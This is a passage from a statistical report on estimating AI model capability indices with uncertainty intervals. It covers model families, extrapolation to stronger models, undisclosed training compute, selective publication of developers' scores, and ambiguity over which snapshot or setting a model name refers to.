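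The target's distance from the known models depends on how many members of its family have scores. The estimator starts from the distribution of efficiency across all families and updates it with the scores of the tested members. When many members have been tested, their scores largely determine the family's efficiency, but when none have, its efficiency could be that of any family in the population. Cai and colleagues don't discuss families with no tested members, but this result follows from their formula.

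Their interval algorithm repeats three draws many times. It draws the estimator's parameters from a normal distribution centred on the fitted values, then an efficiency for the target's family from its distribution given the scores of the family's tested members, and then a score from a beta distribution around the expected score. The efficiencies drawn vary more when the target has no tested relatives. In the invented example, suppose that the 3 points of scatter around the line combine a standard deviation of 2.5 points between families with one of 1.66 points within them. To isolate the effect of family, suppose also that the line and both standard deviations are known exactly.

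| Tested members of the target's family | 90% interval |
|---|---|
| None | ±4.9 |
| One | ±3.6 |
| Three | ±3.1 |
| Very many | ±2.7 |

Testing one related model gives more than half of the possible improvement. If the developer of a large model has also released a small one, testing the small one may be the way to narrow the large model's interval that takes the least effort.

The model family also matters more for some skills than for others. The fitted coefficients for parameter count and training tokens are 0.43 and 0.77 for mathematics, but only 0.19 and 0.32 for instruction following. The statistical model fixes the spread between families at one for both skills, so size and data are much less useful for predicting how well an untested family follows instructions. Cai and colleagues attribute this to developers often adding instruction following after the main training run.

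### Does the evidence cover new families?

Cai and colleagues fitted their model to the scores of 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks, taken from two versions of a public leaderboard. Each family has fewer than two models on average, partly because they count a fine-tuned version as a separate family from its base model. They separate the two because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict.

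The paper's 95% intervals appear to have high coverage, though it gives no percentage. That coverage was measured on withheld models that each had a smaller relative in the data. The test therefore supports predicting a 70-billion-parameter model's capabilities from its 8-billion-parameter sibling, but not predicting those of a model from a wholly new family.

A separate comparison of point predictions doesn't fill this gap, because it includes no intervals. Its description also says that the withheld models' families were excluded from the data, but one of the methods compared fits a separate starting level for each family, which is impossible for a family without data. That method had an average error of 4.8 percentage points, against 14.2 for the same method without family information and 7.1 for the latent-variable model. The difference between 4.8 and 14.2 suggests that relatives of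 the withheld models were in the data.

The finding that estimation error adds little to the width has the same limitation. Cai and colleagues fixed the parameters and the family's efficiency at their average values and drew only the final scores, and the intervals stayed nearly as wide. But in those tests, the relatives' scores had already narrowed down the family's efficiency. For an untested family, the uncertainty could be far larger. For example, suppose a benchmark depends on a single skill with a weight of one, and a model would score 50% on it if its family were average. If the family's efficiency is drawn from the population, the 90% range for the model's expected score runs from 16% to 84%, before any scatter is added.

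Even that range assumes that the new family resembles past ones. Cai and colleagues call their families a working grouping rather than a random sample of all possible families, and they present the uncertainty as conditional on the fitted model. The model also gives every family the same slopes, although Ruan and colleagues found a slope four times as steep in Llama-2 as in OPT. If slopes differ, results from a small model are less useful for predicting a much larger one in the same family. For example, if slopes varied across families with a standard deviation of 2 index points per tenfold increase in compute, a relative tested at 10^25 would leave an extra 2 points of error at 10^26 and 4 at 10^27. Cai and colleagues leave family-specific slopes to future work.

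Some of the parameter intervals are also unreliable. When the researchers simulated data from their own model, the 95% intervals for the scaling coefficients mostly contained the true value about 95% of the time. The intervals for the benchmarks' offsets, which represent how easy each benchmark is, were less accurate. With 200 families and ten benchmarks, their coverage ranged from 53% to 98%, and it was often lower than with 100 families, although more data should have helped. This may matter little while scatter accounts for most of the width of a capability estimate's interval, but it shows that an interval can miss the true value too often even when the statistical model is exactly right.

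### Distance in capability

A target can also differ from the reference models by being better than all of them. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tests how this affects methods that predict a model's full benchmark score from its answers to a few questions. It compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. Every method had the reference models' answers to all the questions, but the target's answers to only 50.

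The researchers split the models into references and targets in two ways. For interpolation, they chose three quarters at random as references and used the rest as targets. For extrapolation, they used the weakest half as references and the strongest 30% as targets, which is closer to what happens when a new leading model comes out. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

| Method, with 50 questions | Average error when interpolating (percentage points) | Average error when extrapolating (percentage points) |
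|---|---|---|
| Average score on a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on the random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Filling in the table by principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| GP-IRT, an earlier method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Plain sampling means giving the model 50 random questions and reporting its average score. In interpolation, using a regression to predict the full score from the 50 answers cut the error by 37% on average across the benchmarks, more than most of the elaborate methods for choosing informative questions did. In extrapolation, the same regression had about three times the error of plain sampling. None of the earlier methods consistently beat plain sampling on the stronger models. GP-IRT, which combines a model of question difficulty with a weighted average of the answers, came closest.

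Increasing the number of questions from 50 to 200 reduced the error of plain sampling from 4.6 to 2.0 percentage points, but that of the regression only from 13.6 to 11.1. Most of the regression's error is therefore bias, which probably arises because a regression fitted on weak models pulls its predictions towards their scores.

The regression's average error was almost five times as large when extrapolating as when interpolating, so an interval based on the interpolation errors would be far too narrow for a new leading model. Methods that set an interval's width from past errors, such as conformal prediction, need some adjustment if the past cases were easier to predict.

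Zhang and colleagues also measured similarity directly, by how often two models get the same questions right or wrong:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models score 80% and 60%, for example, chance alone would make their results match on 56% of questions. If they actually match on 78%, their similarity is 0.5. The researchers averaged each target's similarity over all the reference models. For almost every method except plain sampling, targets with lower similarity tended to have larger errors. Unlike compute or family, this measure reflects what the models actually do, but calculating it this way requires the target's answers to the whole benchmark, which already give its score. A sample of answers could give a rough version.

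### Correcting the extrapolation with a few tests

The method that did beat plain sampling in both settings was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which Zhang and colleagues adapted from other areas of statistics. It uses the reference models to predict the target's result on each question, but takes the overall level from the target's own answers:

estimate = score on tested questions + share untested × (average prediction for untested questions − average prediction for tested questions)

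Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the target gets 80% of a random 50 right. A simple prediction for each question is the share of weaker models that answered it correctly, which averages 70% on the tested questions and 66% on the others. The tested questions were apparently easier, so the estimate is 80 + 0.95 × (66 − 70), or 76.2%. The predictions are about ten points too low for this model, but that doesn't matter because the formula uses only the difference between the two averages.

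AIPW beat plain sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks when extrapolating, but the gains were modest. With 50 questions, it reduced the error by 30% when interpolating and 13% when extrapolating. With 200 questions, it reduced the extrapolation error by only 2%. AIPW helps more when its predictions closely track the target model's results from question to question, and weak models' results are poor predictors of which questions a much stronger model will miss.

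Plain sampling with twice as many questions did better than AIPW on the stronger models, with an average error of 3.1 percentage points against 4.0. Zhang and colleagues' averages don't support their claim that doubling the sample also beats every method when interpolating. Regression with 50 questions had an error of 2.9 points there, against 3.3 for plain sampling with 100.

The same idea can provide an interval. Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, which came out in July, arrange the scores in a table with models as rows and questions as columns, and fill in the missing entries from patterns shared across models. They then correct the average prediction by the average error on the questions the target has actually answered:

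estimate = average prediction over all questions + average of (actual − predicted) over tested questions

For this correction, the method splits the tested questions into ten groups and predicts each group without using the target's results on it. Otherwise the predictions would fit the tested questions too well and the errors would look too small. The method also scales the predictions by how closely they track the actual results, so it falls back to plain sampling if the predictions are useless.

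The width of the interval depends on how much the scores and the prediction errors vary, so a poor extrapolation widens the interval rather than biasing the estimate. On five benchmarks, including software engineering and translation, the 90% intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time. When the target model had answered only a small share of the questions, the intervals were on average over 20% narrower than those from plain sampling. The method needed about 45% of the questions to match the precision of plain sampling with 60%.

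Fisch and colleagues also tried keeping only the weakest reference models, with half the questions tested. The method still saved some testing, but less than with stronger or randomly chosen reference models. The intervals became wider but remained valid, as they should when the target is far from the known models.

The guarantee holds for large numbers of questions, so it is of little use on a benchmark with only a handful of long tasks, such as RE-Bench. The tested questions must also be a random sample, so scores a developer has chosen to publish can't replace them. And the guarantee applies only to the score on the benchmark the questions come from, whereas an index draws on many benchmarks.

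Direct tests, when someone can run them, are far more informative than metadata. Suppose the hypothetical target model gets about half of 50 random questions right on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope. The standard deviation is 7 percentage points for sampling error in the score and 10 for Epoch's typical benchmark noise. Together they give an interval of ±3.8 index points, half as wide as the interval from compute alone. For a model at 10^27, the compute-based interval widens to ±10.9, but 50 questions from a suitably harder benchmark would still give ±3.8.

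### When the relation itself changes

Every distance formula assumes that the relation fitted to the reference models still holds for the target. This assumption can fail, as it did with reasoning models, which are language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers strengthen this behavior by rewarding correct solutions during training. OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models did far better in mathematics and programming than earlier models of similar size, so a line fitted to those earlier models predicted scores that were too low for reasoning models.

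Suppose that this kind of training adds 8 index points at any level of compute and that none of the eight invented reference models had it. The line predicts 140 ± 6.2 for a reasoning model at 10^25, but such models would average 148. The 90% interval would contain the actual index only about 28% of the time at 10^25 and about 46% of the time at 10^26, where the interval is wider. The interval is therefore less reliable at the centre of the data, where the formula puts the distance at zero.

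Adding a yes-or-no feature for reasoning doesn't solve the problem if every reference model has the value "no", because the feature then has no variance and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined. Statistical software often drops such a feature automatically, which returns the distance to zero. A family term is little better if past families differ by a standard deviation of 2.5 points, because a jump of 8 points is more than three standard deviations.

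If one tested reasoning model at 10^25 is added to the reference set, and reasoning models follow a parallel line with the same scatter, the interval for a second reasoning model at 10^25 is ±8.2. That is wider than ±6.2, but it is centred in roughly the right place.

Before any such model exists, one option is to fit several plausible curves and treat their disagreement as a further source of error:

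total variance = average variance within the curves + variance between their predictions

In the example, one curve could continue the straight line, another could flatten to half the slope just beyond the largest reference model, and a third could steepen to twice the slope at the same point. All three fit the eight reference models equally well because they differ only where there is no data. The table weights the three curves equally and uses the same variance within each.

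| Training compute | Predictions of the three curves | Standard deviation between them | Interval from the line alone | Interval with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 140, 140, 140 | 0 | ±6.2 | ±6.2 |
| 10^26 | 146.8, 148, 150.4 | 1.5 | ±7.6 | ±8.2 |
| 10^27 | 150.8, 156, 166.4 | 6.5 | ±10.9 | ±16.7 |

Disagreement between the curves adds little to the interval's width at 10^26 but accounts for most of it at 10^27. The combined interval is approximate because a mixture of curves doesn't have normally distributed errors. It also depends on which curves are chosen. Three curves that bend only slightly would agree closely and make the estimate look more certain than it is.

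The three curves coincide at 10^25, so including all three doesn't widen the interval for the reasoning model. Covering that model requires an alternative relation that allows a jump in score at the same compute. If an analyst gives an 8-point jump a 20% probability, the estimate at 10^25 moves to 141.6 and the interval widens to ±8.8, or about 133 to 150, which includes 148. But neither the probability nor the size of the jump can be estimated from the eight reference models. Both have to come from judgement or from a record of how often such relations have failed before, and by how much.

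## What missing facts and missing scores add

The distance formulas treat the target model's training compute as known, but for many of the strongest models only the developer knows it. Some scores are missing too, and missing scores can do more harm than missing facts, because a developer who chooses which results to publish can shift the centre of the estimate as well as change its width.

### How much developers leave out

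*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines the public record on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. All 35 open-weight models have a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed models, whose weights the public cannot download, do not. Those 19 include every closed model in the sample from 2026. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Costa picked the systems by hand, partly because they had the records needed to compare compute with capability. Open-weight models in general are therefore probably less well documented than these 35.

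Only seven of the 62 systems have both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, and all seven are closed. An estimator that predicts time horizons from compute would therefore have one fewer reference model than the invented example.

Epoch AI's database is the largest public collection of such facts. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, it has training compute for 1,429 of 3,731 models (38%) and parameter counts for 2,377 (64%). Those percentages cover machine-learning models of every kind and age. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that have withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for the most resource-intensive recent models.

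Developers seem to be disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades them out of 100, and the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The 2025 edition added indicators and companies, so changes in developers' behaviour may not explain the whole fall.

Gaps like these can distort a trend. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks actual counts have probably grown more than this suggests, because the leading developers have stopped reporting them.

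### From unknown compute to a wider interval

When a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it. One method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reached, which is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs. For the image model ImageGPT, 2,500 chip-days at an assumed 30% gives 8.1 × 10^21 operations, while 50% would give 1.35 × 10^22. The other main method calculates the number of operations from the model's architecture and the amount of training data.

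Epoch AI's *Estimation* defines three grades of confidence as 90% intervals: within a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". GPT-4's estimate is Speculative because Epoch had to rely on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. The grade describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size. This is usually compute, but a model can get a poor grade because of its dataset alone. Epoch assigns grades by considering which details it had to assume, so the 90% is a judgement, not a measured coverage rate.

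Converting a grade into index points means multiplying its standard deviation by the slope of the line. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre. Here that distance is a factor of 10, which is one unit on the base-10 logarithmic scale, so the standard deviation is 1/1.645, or 0.61 units. In the invented example, the line rises by 8 index points per unit, so unknown compute adds an error of 8 × 0.61, or 4.9 points.

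| What is known about the target's compute | Standard deviation (log10 units) | Added error (index points) | 90% interval around 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 0 | 0 | ±7.6 |
| Within a factor of 3 (Confident) | 0.29 | 2.3 | ±9.0 |
| Within a factor of 10 (Likely) | 0.61 | 4.9 | ±12.5 |
| Within a factor of 31 (Speculative) | 0.91 | 7.3 | ±16.5 |

The total uncertainty comes from adding variances, since standard deviations don't add. For the Likely grade, the fitted line and the scatter contribute a variance of 15.5, and the unknown compute adds 23.7. Another 2.0 comes from the possibility that the true compute may lie further from the reference models, where error in the slope matters more. The total is 41.1, which gives a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

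An analyst who enters a best guess of 10^26 and treats it as fact gets a 90% interval of ±7.6. If the guess is only accurate to within a factor of 10, that interval will contain the actual index about 75% of the time. The output doesn't show this, because the formula has no term for uncertainty in its inputs.

### Drawing several guesses

Multiple imputation, which the statistician Donald Rubin devised, replaces a missing value with several plausible ones. The analyst draws m values from the range that the evidence allows, runs the estimator once with each, and averages the results. Rubin's rule then gives the variance:

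total variance = within + (1 + 1/m) × between

"Within" is the average variance of the separate runs, and "between" is the variance of their estimates. The 1/m term accounts for the limited number of draws.

Suppose five draws for the target's compute are 25.2, 25.7, 26.0, 26.3 and 26.8 on the logarithmic scale. The line predicts indices of 141.6, 145.6, 148, 150.4 and 154.4. Their variance is 23.4, and the average variance within the runs is 17.0. Rubin's rule gives a total variance of 17.0 + 1.2 × 23.4, or 45.1, and an interval of ±13.0 with the same multiplier as before. With hundreds of draws, the interval would settle at ±12.5, the figure in the table. A single draw has no between-run variance, so filling in one guess leaves the uncertainty about compute out of the interval.

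The direct calculation is easier for a straight line with one unknown input. Imputation is more useful when several facts are missing at once. For example, parameter count and training tokens tend to rise together, and drawing them as a pair preserves that correlation. Release date, developer and price can narrow the range of the draws.

Reference models can also lack facts, and the simplest response is to drop the models that do. This doesn't bias the fitted line if, among models with the same compute, disclosure is unrelated to capability. If a developer hides its compute only because the figure is large, dropping its model doesn't bias the slope, but the remaining data cover a shorter range and the target lies further outside it. If developers that withhold compute also have better training recipes, a line fitted to models with disclosed compute would underestimate the rest, much as a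 line fitted before reasoning models underestimated them. Costa argues against treating missing compute as random, since disclosure depends on the developer, the type of access and the date.

Dropping models can also remove the kind of model the target is. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a study of how much scale contributes to progress, leaves out ten reasoning models because its data do not record the compute they use while answering. Adding them back made progress at the frontier look less dependent on scale, though scale remained the largest contributor.

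Filling in a reference model's compute requires more care than filling in the target's. The draws should depend on the reference model's known capability index. Otherwise, the imputed compute is too weakly related to capability and the slope comes out too shallow. The draws must also include the scatter around the line. If an analyst instead gives four extra reference models exactly the compute that the line implies for their index, all four points land on the line and the residual standard deviation falls from 3 points to 2.3 without any new information.

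This can happen by accident, because Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores when other details are scarce. Epoch AI warns users to exclude those estimates from any analysis of how scores relate to compute, and labels them so that users can filter them out. The estimates don't help with the target model either, because an index predicted from compute that was itself inferred from the model's scores adds no information beyond those scores.

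### When the reference models' compute is wrong

An error in the target's compute affects one estimate, but random errors in the reference models' compute tend to flatten the line used for every estimate. These errors spread the recorded compute values further apart without changing the models' capabilities, so the same rise in capability covers a wider range of compute. The models with the highest recorded compute are also more likely to have had their compute overestimated, so their capability tends to be lower than the recorded figure suggests.

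With many reference models, the average effect on the slope is:

fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the true inputs and E is the variance of the errors, both on the logarithmic scale. In the invented example, V is 0.24. The table shows roughly what would happen if the recorded compute of all eight reference models contained independent errors.

| 90% range of the errors in reference compute | Fitted slope | Estimate at 10^26 | Estimate at 10^27 |
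|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 8.0 | 148 | 156 |
| Factor of 3 either way | 5.9 | 145.9 | 151.8 |
| Factor of 10 either way | 3.1 | 143.1 | 146.3 |

Even the errors allowed by Epoch's best grade would reduce the slope here by a quarter, because the eight models span little more than a factor of 25 in compute. Over a range of many orders of magnitude, V would be much larger and the same errors would barely change the slope.

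The flattened line can be appropriate when the target comes from the same population as the reference models and its recorded compute contains the same kind of error. A high recorded value is then probably partly an overestimate, and the shallower slope corrects for that. The scatter around the line already includes the effect of noisy inputs, so adding a separate term for the target's unknown compute would count that error twice. But a new leading model may be larger than all the reference models for reasons unrelated to recording errors, and its developer may have published its exact compute. For such a model, the flattened line gives an estimate that is too low, by about 2 points at 10^26 if the errors are within a factor of 3.

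An errors-in-variables regression corrects the slope by dividing it by V / (V + E). The corrected slope is less precise. With errors within a factor of 3, its standard error rises from about 2.4 to 3.2 points per tenfold increase in compute. The analyst also has to know how large the errors are, and Epoch's grades give a rough estimate if the grades are right.

Some errors add scatter around the line without flattening it. If Epoch assumes that every training run reached 40% of peak speed, and the real figures vary around 40%, the true compute scatters around the recorded value. Statisticians call this Berkson error. A misreported chip count does flatten the line, because the recorded value then scatters around the true one. Epoch's estimates surely contain both kinds of error, so the table above is closer to a worst case for each grade than to a forecast.

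A shallow slope doesn't prove that the inputs are bad either, since slopes can evidently differ for reasons other than poor records. Ho and colleagues fitted capability against the logarithm of compute within each of three families of Meta's Llama models. The slope was 0.18 for the first generation and 0.20 for Llama 2, but only 0.12 for Llama 3.1. Llama 2 is one of the best-documented recent models, and they found no convincing reason for the lower slope in Llama 3.1.

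### Why a score is missing

How much harm a missing score does depends on why it is missing. If a test run crashed for reasons unrelated to the model, the score is missing completely at random, and the estimate only loses precision.

Scores are "missing at random" when the gaps depend only on things the analyst has recorded. For example, nobody runs a 2023 model on a 2026 benchmark, but an estimator can allow for that gap by using the model's release date. This works only if the models with and without scores overlap on the recorded traits. In Costa's sample, METR horizons exist for 26 closed models and no open-weight ones. Being open-weight explains every gap among the open models, but the sample has no data on how compute relates to the horizon for them.

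A score is "missing not at random" when its chance of being missing depends on the score itself, even after accounting for all the recorded data. This happens when a developer runs a benchmark, dislikes the result and leaves it out of the announcement.

Estimation methods usually rely on this not happening. Cai and colleagues used 285 models, but only 98 appear in both versions of the leaderboard, so the other 187 lack at least half of the twelve scores. The researchers assume that whether a score is missing is independent of the score itself, given the model's underlying abilities. This assumption can hold even if weak models have more gaps than strong ones, but it fails if a model is absent from a benchmark because it does worse there than its abilities imply.

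For a leaderboard, it is fairly plausible that whether a score is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. The organisers ran every submission on the same questions, so developers could not pick the benchmarks on which their model looked best, although they could still decide whether to submit it. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap between the two versions doesn't rule out bias if scores are missing for reasons that depend on their values. Handling that case would require explicitly modelling why scores go missing, which they leave to future work.

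### What selective publication does

Selective reporting is harder to prove directly when developers publish their own scores. They have an obvious incentive to leave out bad results, and outsiders rarely see what was left out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes companies as generally willing to disclose evaluations of their models but much less open about the methods. This shows that companies could select which results to publish, but not that they do. Researchers who forecast time horizons from published scores have also suspected selection.

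Accurate scores can make a model look better than it is if its developer publishes mainly its strongest results. Claude models tend to score higher on coding, and lower on image tasks, than their index predicts, and Ho and colleagues found signs of the reverse in Google's Gemini models. If Anthropic announced mainly coding results and Google mainly image results, both companies' models would look better than they are overall.

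Selective publication shifts the centre of the estimate. Suppose a model scores around 50% on a set of benchmarks with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and Epoch's typical noise, so that each score estimates the index with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The developer runs many such benchmarks and publishes only the results that are better than the model's true capability would predict. Each published score overstates the index by 1.5 points on average. An analyst who doesn't know about the selection averages the published scores and calculates an interval as if they were a fair sample.

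| Published scores | Claimed 90% interval | Average error | How often the interval contains the true index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±1.6 | +1.5 | A little over half the time |
| 16 | ±0.8 | +1.5 | Less than 1% of the time |

More scores make the interval less reliable, because they narrow it without moving its centre. With 16 scores, an interval around the uncorrected estimate would have to widen to ±1.9 to contain the true index 90% of the time, and most of it would lie above the true index. If the analyst knew the selection rule and lowered the estimate by 1.5 points, ±0.5 would be enough.

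In practice, nobody outside the developer knows the rule. An analyst who considers every selection effect from zero to the full 1.5 points equally likely can lower the estimate by about 0.8 points and add an error with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. This correction is a guess, but reporting the uncorrected estimate is also a guess, because it assumes there is no selection. The full 1.5 points is probably too much for familiar benchmarks, because people are likely to ask why a developer omitted a test on which all its rivals report a score. Developers have more freedom to omit scores on new and obscure benchmarks.

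Backtests on published scores can't detect selective publication. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress this way, so the errors they report describe only scores that someone chose to publish. An outsider could check for selection by picking benchmarks missing from the developer's announcement, running the model on them and comparing the results with the predictions. If the results were consistently lower than predicted, selection would be the likely cause.

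Epoch's index has limited exposure to selective reporting. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, 14 of its 59 benchmarks rely on scores reported by developers, and the rest use scores from Epoch's own tests or outside leaderboards. The 14 are mostly older tests, such as HellaSwag and MMLU, that are too easy to measure current leading models well, so selective reporting would mainly affect estimates for older or weaker models.

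When a model has several scores on a benchmark, from different levels of reasoning effort or different providers, Epoch keeps the highest to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This is reasonable if the settings differ in how well the model performs. But if two settings are equally good and chance varies each score with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the higher score will be 2.8 points too high on average. With five such settings, the highest will be 5.8 points too high. Models with scores from many settings therefore get a small advantage over models tested once.

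### Doing without metadata

The ECI avoids the problems with undisclosed compute by using only benchmark scores. Neither secrecy about a model's size nor errors in other models' compute figures can bias its index. Researchers can also compare the index with training compute without having assumed a relation between the two, provided that nobody inferred the compute figures from the same scores.

Once a model has taken some tests, leaving out its metadata widens the interval only slightly. In the invented example, fifty random questions from a suitable benchmark gave an interval of ±3.8 points. Adding compute known to within a factor of 10, which alone gives ±12.5, would narrow that only to about ±3.6, and exact compute would narrow it only to ±3.4. Once a model has the four mid-range scores that Epoch requires, its compute adds almost nothing, and the risk of bias from badly recorded facts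 probably outweighs the gain.

The ECI gives no estimate for a model until its first scores arrive. A model that a developer has announced but not released, or uses only in-house, may go months without scores, and these are often the models people most want estimates for. For them, an interval of ±12.5 is far better than none. For the invented target, it runs from about 135 to 161. The target is therefore probably not much weaker than the average reference model, but the interval is too wide to show whether it is better than the best of them.

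## What to do when it is unclear which model is meant

The interval around a capability estimate applies to one model tested under one set of conditions. A name such as "GPT-4" can refer to several models, and people can run each in several ways. An estimate may therefore be right for one meaning of the name and several points off for another.

### How a name becomes ambiguous

Programs usually reach a model through an API, which receives prompts at an address called an endpoint and returns text. With many providers, a model name without a date points to whichever snapshot they currently serve. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, cost savings and infrastructure changes as reasons providers modify a model behind an endpoint, often without notice.

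An older fit of Epoch AI's index listed each model snapshot and setting separately. Its values aren't comparable with current ones, but the gaps within that fit show how much scores can differ among snapshots and settings that share a model name.

| Name | One version or setting | Another | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023: 125.69 | June 2023: 122.18 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024: 121.98 | September 2024: 129.76 | 7.8 |
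| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024: 130.00 | October 2024: 133.59 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Without thinking: 138.07 | With thinking: 142.50 | 4.4 |
| o3 | Medium effort: 144.14 | High effort: 144.25 | 0.1 |

A score recorded only as "GPT-4" could belong to either of two snapshots, and the later one has the lower index. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the gap between snapshots is as large as the ±7.6 margin on the estimate for the invented target, which nobody had tested.

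Near-identical names can also make it unclear which model is meant, even when nothing has changed. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet four months apart, and the June version anchors Epoch's scale at 130. The names GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano differ by one word, but at high effort the old fit put the models at 149.6, 144.1 and 138.8.

Reasoning effort, meaning how much a model may write before it answers, affects scores most when it goes from none to some. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on mock competition math problems without thinking and 78% with thinking, whereas raising o3's effort from medium to high barely changed its index.

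The harness can matter even more. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives two scores, published on the same day in September, for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. If ARC-AGI-3 had the slope of 0.21 that Epoch gives for ARC-AGI, the two scores would imply capabilities 30 index points apart, although the higher capability estimate is very uncertain because 99.9% is so close to the maximum score.

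The company that runs the model can also change it. Some providers quantize a model, which means compressing it by storing its weights at lower precision, and some may send requests to a different model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 produced text with a different distribution from text generated with Meta's published weights.

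Resellers are a greater worry. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to proprietary models, and traced their use to 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of these services to check whether each served the model it claimed to, and 11 failed. Some published scores therefore probably belong to a different model from the one named alongside them.

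Finally, a model may have no official name yet. In spring 2024, a strong model called "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. William Fedus of OpenAI said in May that it was a version of GPT-4o, but "a version" might not mean the exact snapshot that OpenAI released.

### Which results to merge

An analyst who treats every snapshot and setting as a separate model gets a table with many rows and few scores in each. Merging rows leaves fewer gaps, but a merged row may describe a model that doesn't exist.

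Epoch AI now merges only results with the same name and release date, keeping the highest score on each benchmark across settings. Versions of GPT-4o from different days therefore stay separate. A merged row can combine scores from different settings. In the older table, o4-mini's best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 19% at medium effort, compared with 17% at high effort, while its 82% on the mock competition problems came from high effort. A merged row would contain both 19% and 82%, although neither setting produced both scores.

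Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep one canonical setting per model for BenchPress, their score predictor, and usually choose the one the developer emphasizes. Where sources disagree, they prefer the release blog, then the system card, the technical report, the model's Hugging Face page and lastly the main leaderboards. Merging duplicates removed seven models and twelve benchmarks from their raw collection. They merged them partly to avoid inflating their accuracy figures, since it's easy to predict a model's score at one effort level from its score at another.

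Zeng and Papailiopoulos's rule avoids composites, but it lets the developer influence what counts as the model. A score from the release blog also takes precedence over an independent one, although they acknowledge that developers' figures may be too favourable.

Keeping the highest score, by contrast, biases the estimate upward, because a setting is more likely to score highest when its error is positive. The table shows the size of this bias when all the settings are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed.

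| Number of equally good scores | Average error of the highest (standard deviations) | Spread of the highest (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | +0.56 | 0.83 |
| 3 | +0.85 | 0.75 |
| 5 | +1.16 | 0.67 |
| 10 | +1.54 | 0.59 |

The best of three scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. It also varies less than a single score, so the record looks more stable even though it is more biased. The average of the three would have no bias and a spread of 0.58 standard deviations.

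The bias shrinks quickly as the true difference between the settings grows. With two settings, it is 0.56 standard deviations if they are equally good, 0.20 if one is better by one standard deviation, and less than 0.01 if one is better by three.

The size of the bias from Epoch's rule depends on how noisy the scores are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that chance alone shifts a score by 1 to 3 percentage points between runs. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the best of three is 2.6 points too high, which is about half an index point on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope. Recording Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking would understate its index by over 4 points, so the bias from Epoch's rule is the smaller error here. But that bias is in the same direction on every benchmark, so adding benchmarks won't remove it. An evaluator can avoid it by choosing the best setting from one batch of runs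 and recording the score from a fresh run.

The comparison between the target and the reference models will be biased unless the analyst applies the same rule to both.

### Mixing the candidates

Suppose someone asks how capable a model is, and the name they give could refer to either of two snapshots. One has an index of 150 and the other 158, each with a standard deviation of 2. The date of the request suggests a 70% chance that they mean the 150 snapshot. The estimate is then a mixture of the two distributions, weighted by their probabilities. As with the competing curves, its variance is the average variance within the candidates plus the variance between their means, but here both are weighted by probability.

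The mean is 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 158, or 152.4. The variance is 4 from the uncertainty about each snapshot plus 13.4 from the gap between them, so the standard deviation is 4.2 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which model the name refers to, so testing either snapshot further would barely reduce it.

The 90% range runs from 147.1 to 159.9, with 5% of the mixture's probability below it and 5% above. The formula for a normal distribution, the mean plus or minus 1.645 times the standard deviation of 4.2, would give 145.5 to 159.3, which is wrong because the mixture has two peaks.

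The mean, 152.4, describes neither candidate. The index has a 27% chance of being within one point of 150, but only a 14% chance of being within one point of 152.4. Around 154.5, in the valley between the peaks, the chance is 5%. A reader who sees "152.4 ± 4.2" will naturally assume that values near 152.4 are the most likely.

The range can also mislead by leaving out an unlikely candidate. If the 158 snapshot had a probability of 4% instead of 30%, the 90% range would run from about 147 to 154.5 and exclude it. Someone who would lose a lot by underestimating the model should see that candidate listed separately.

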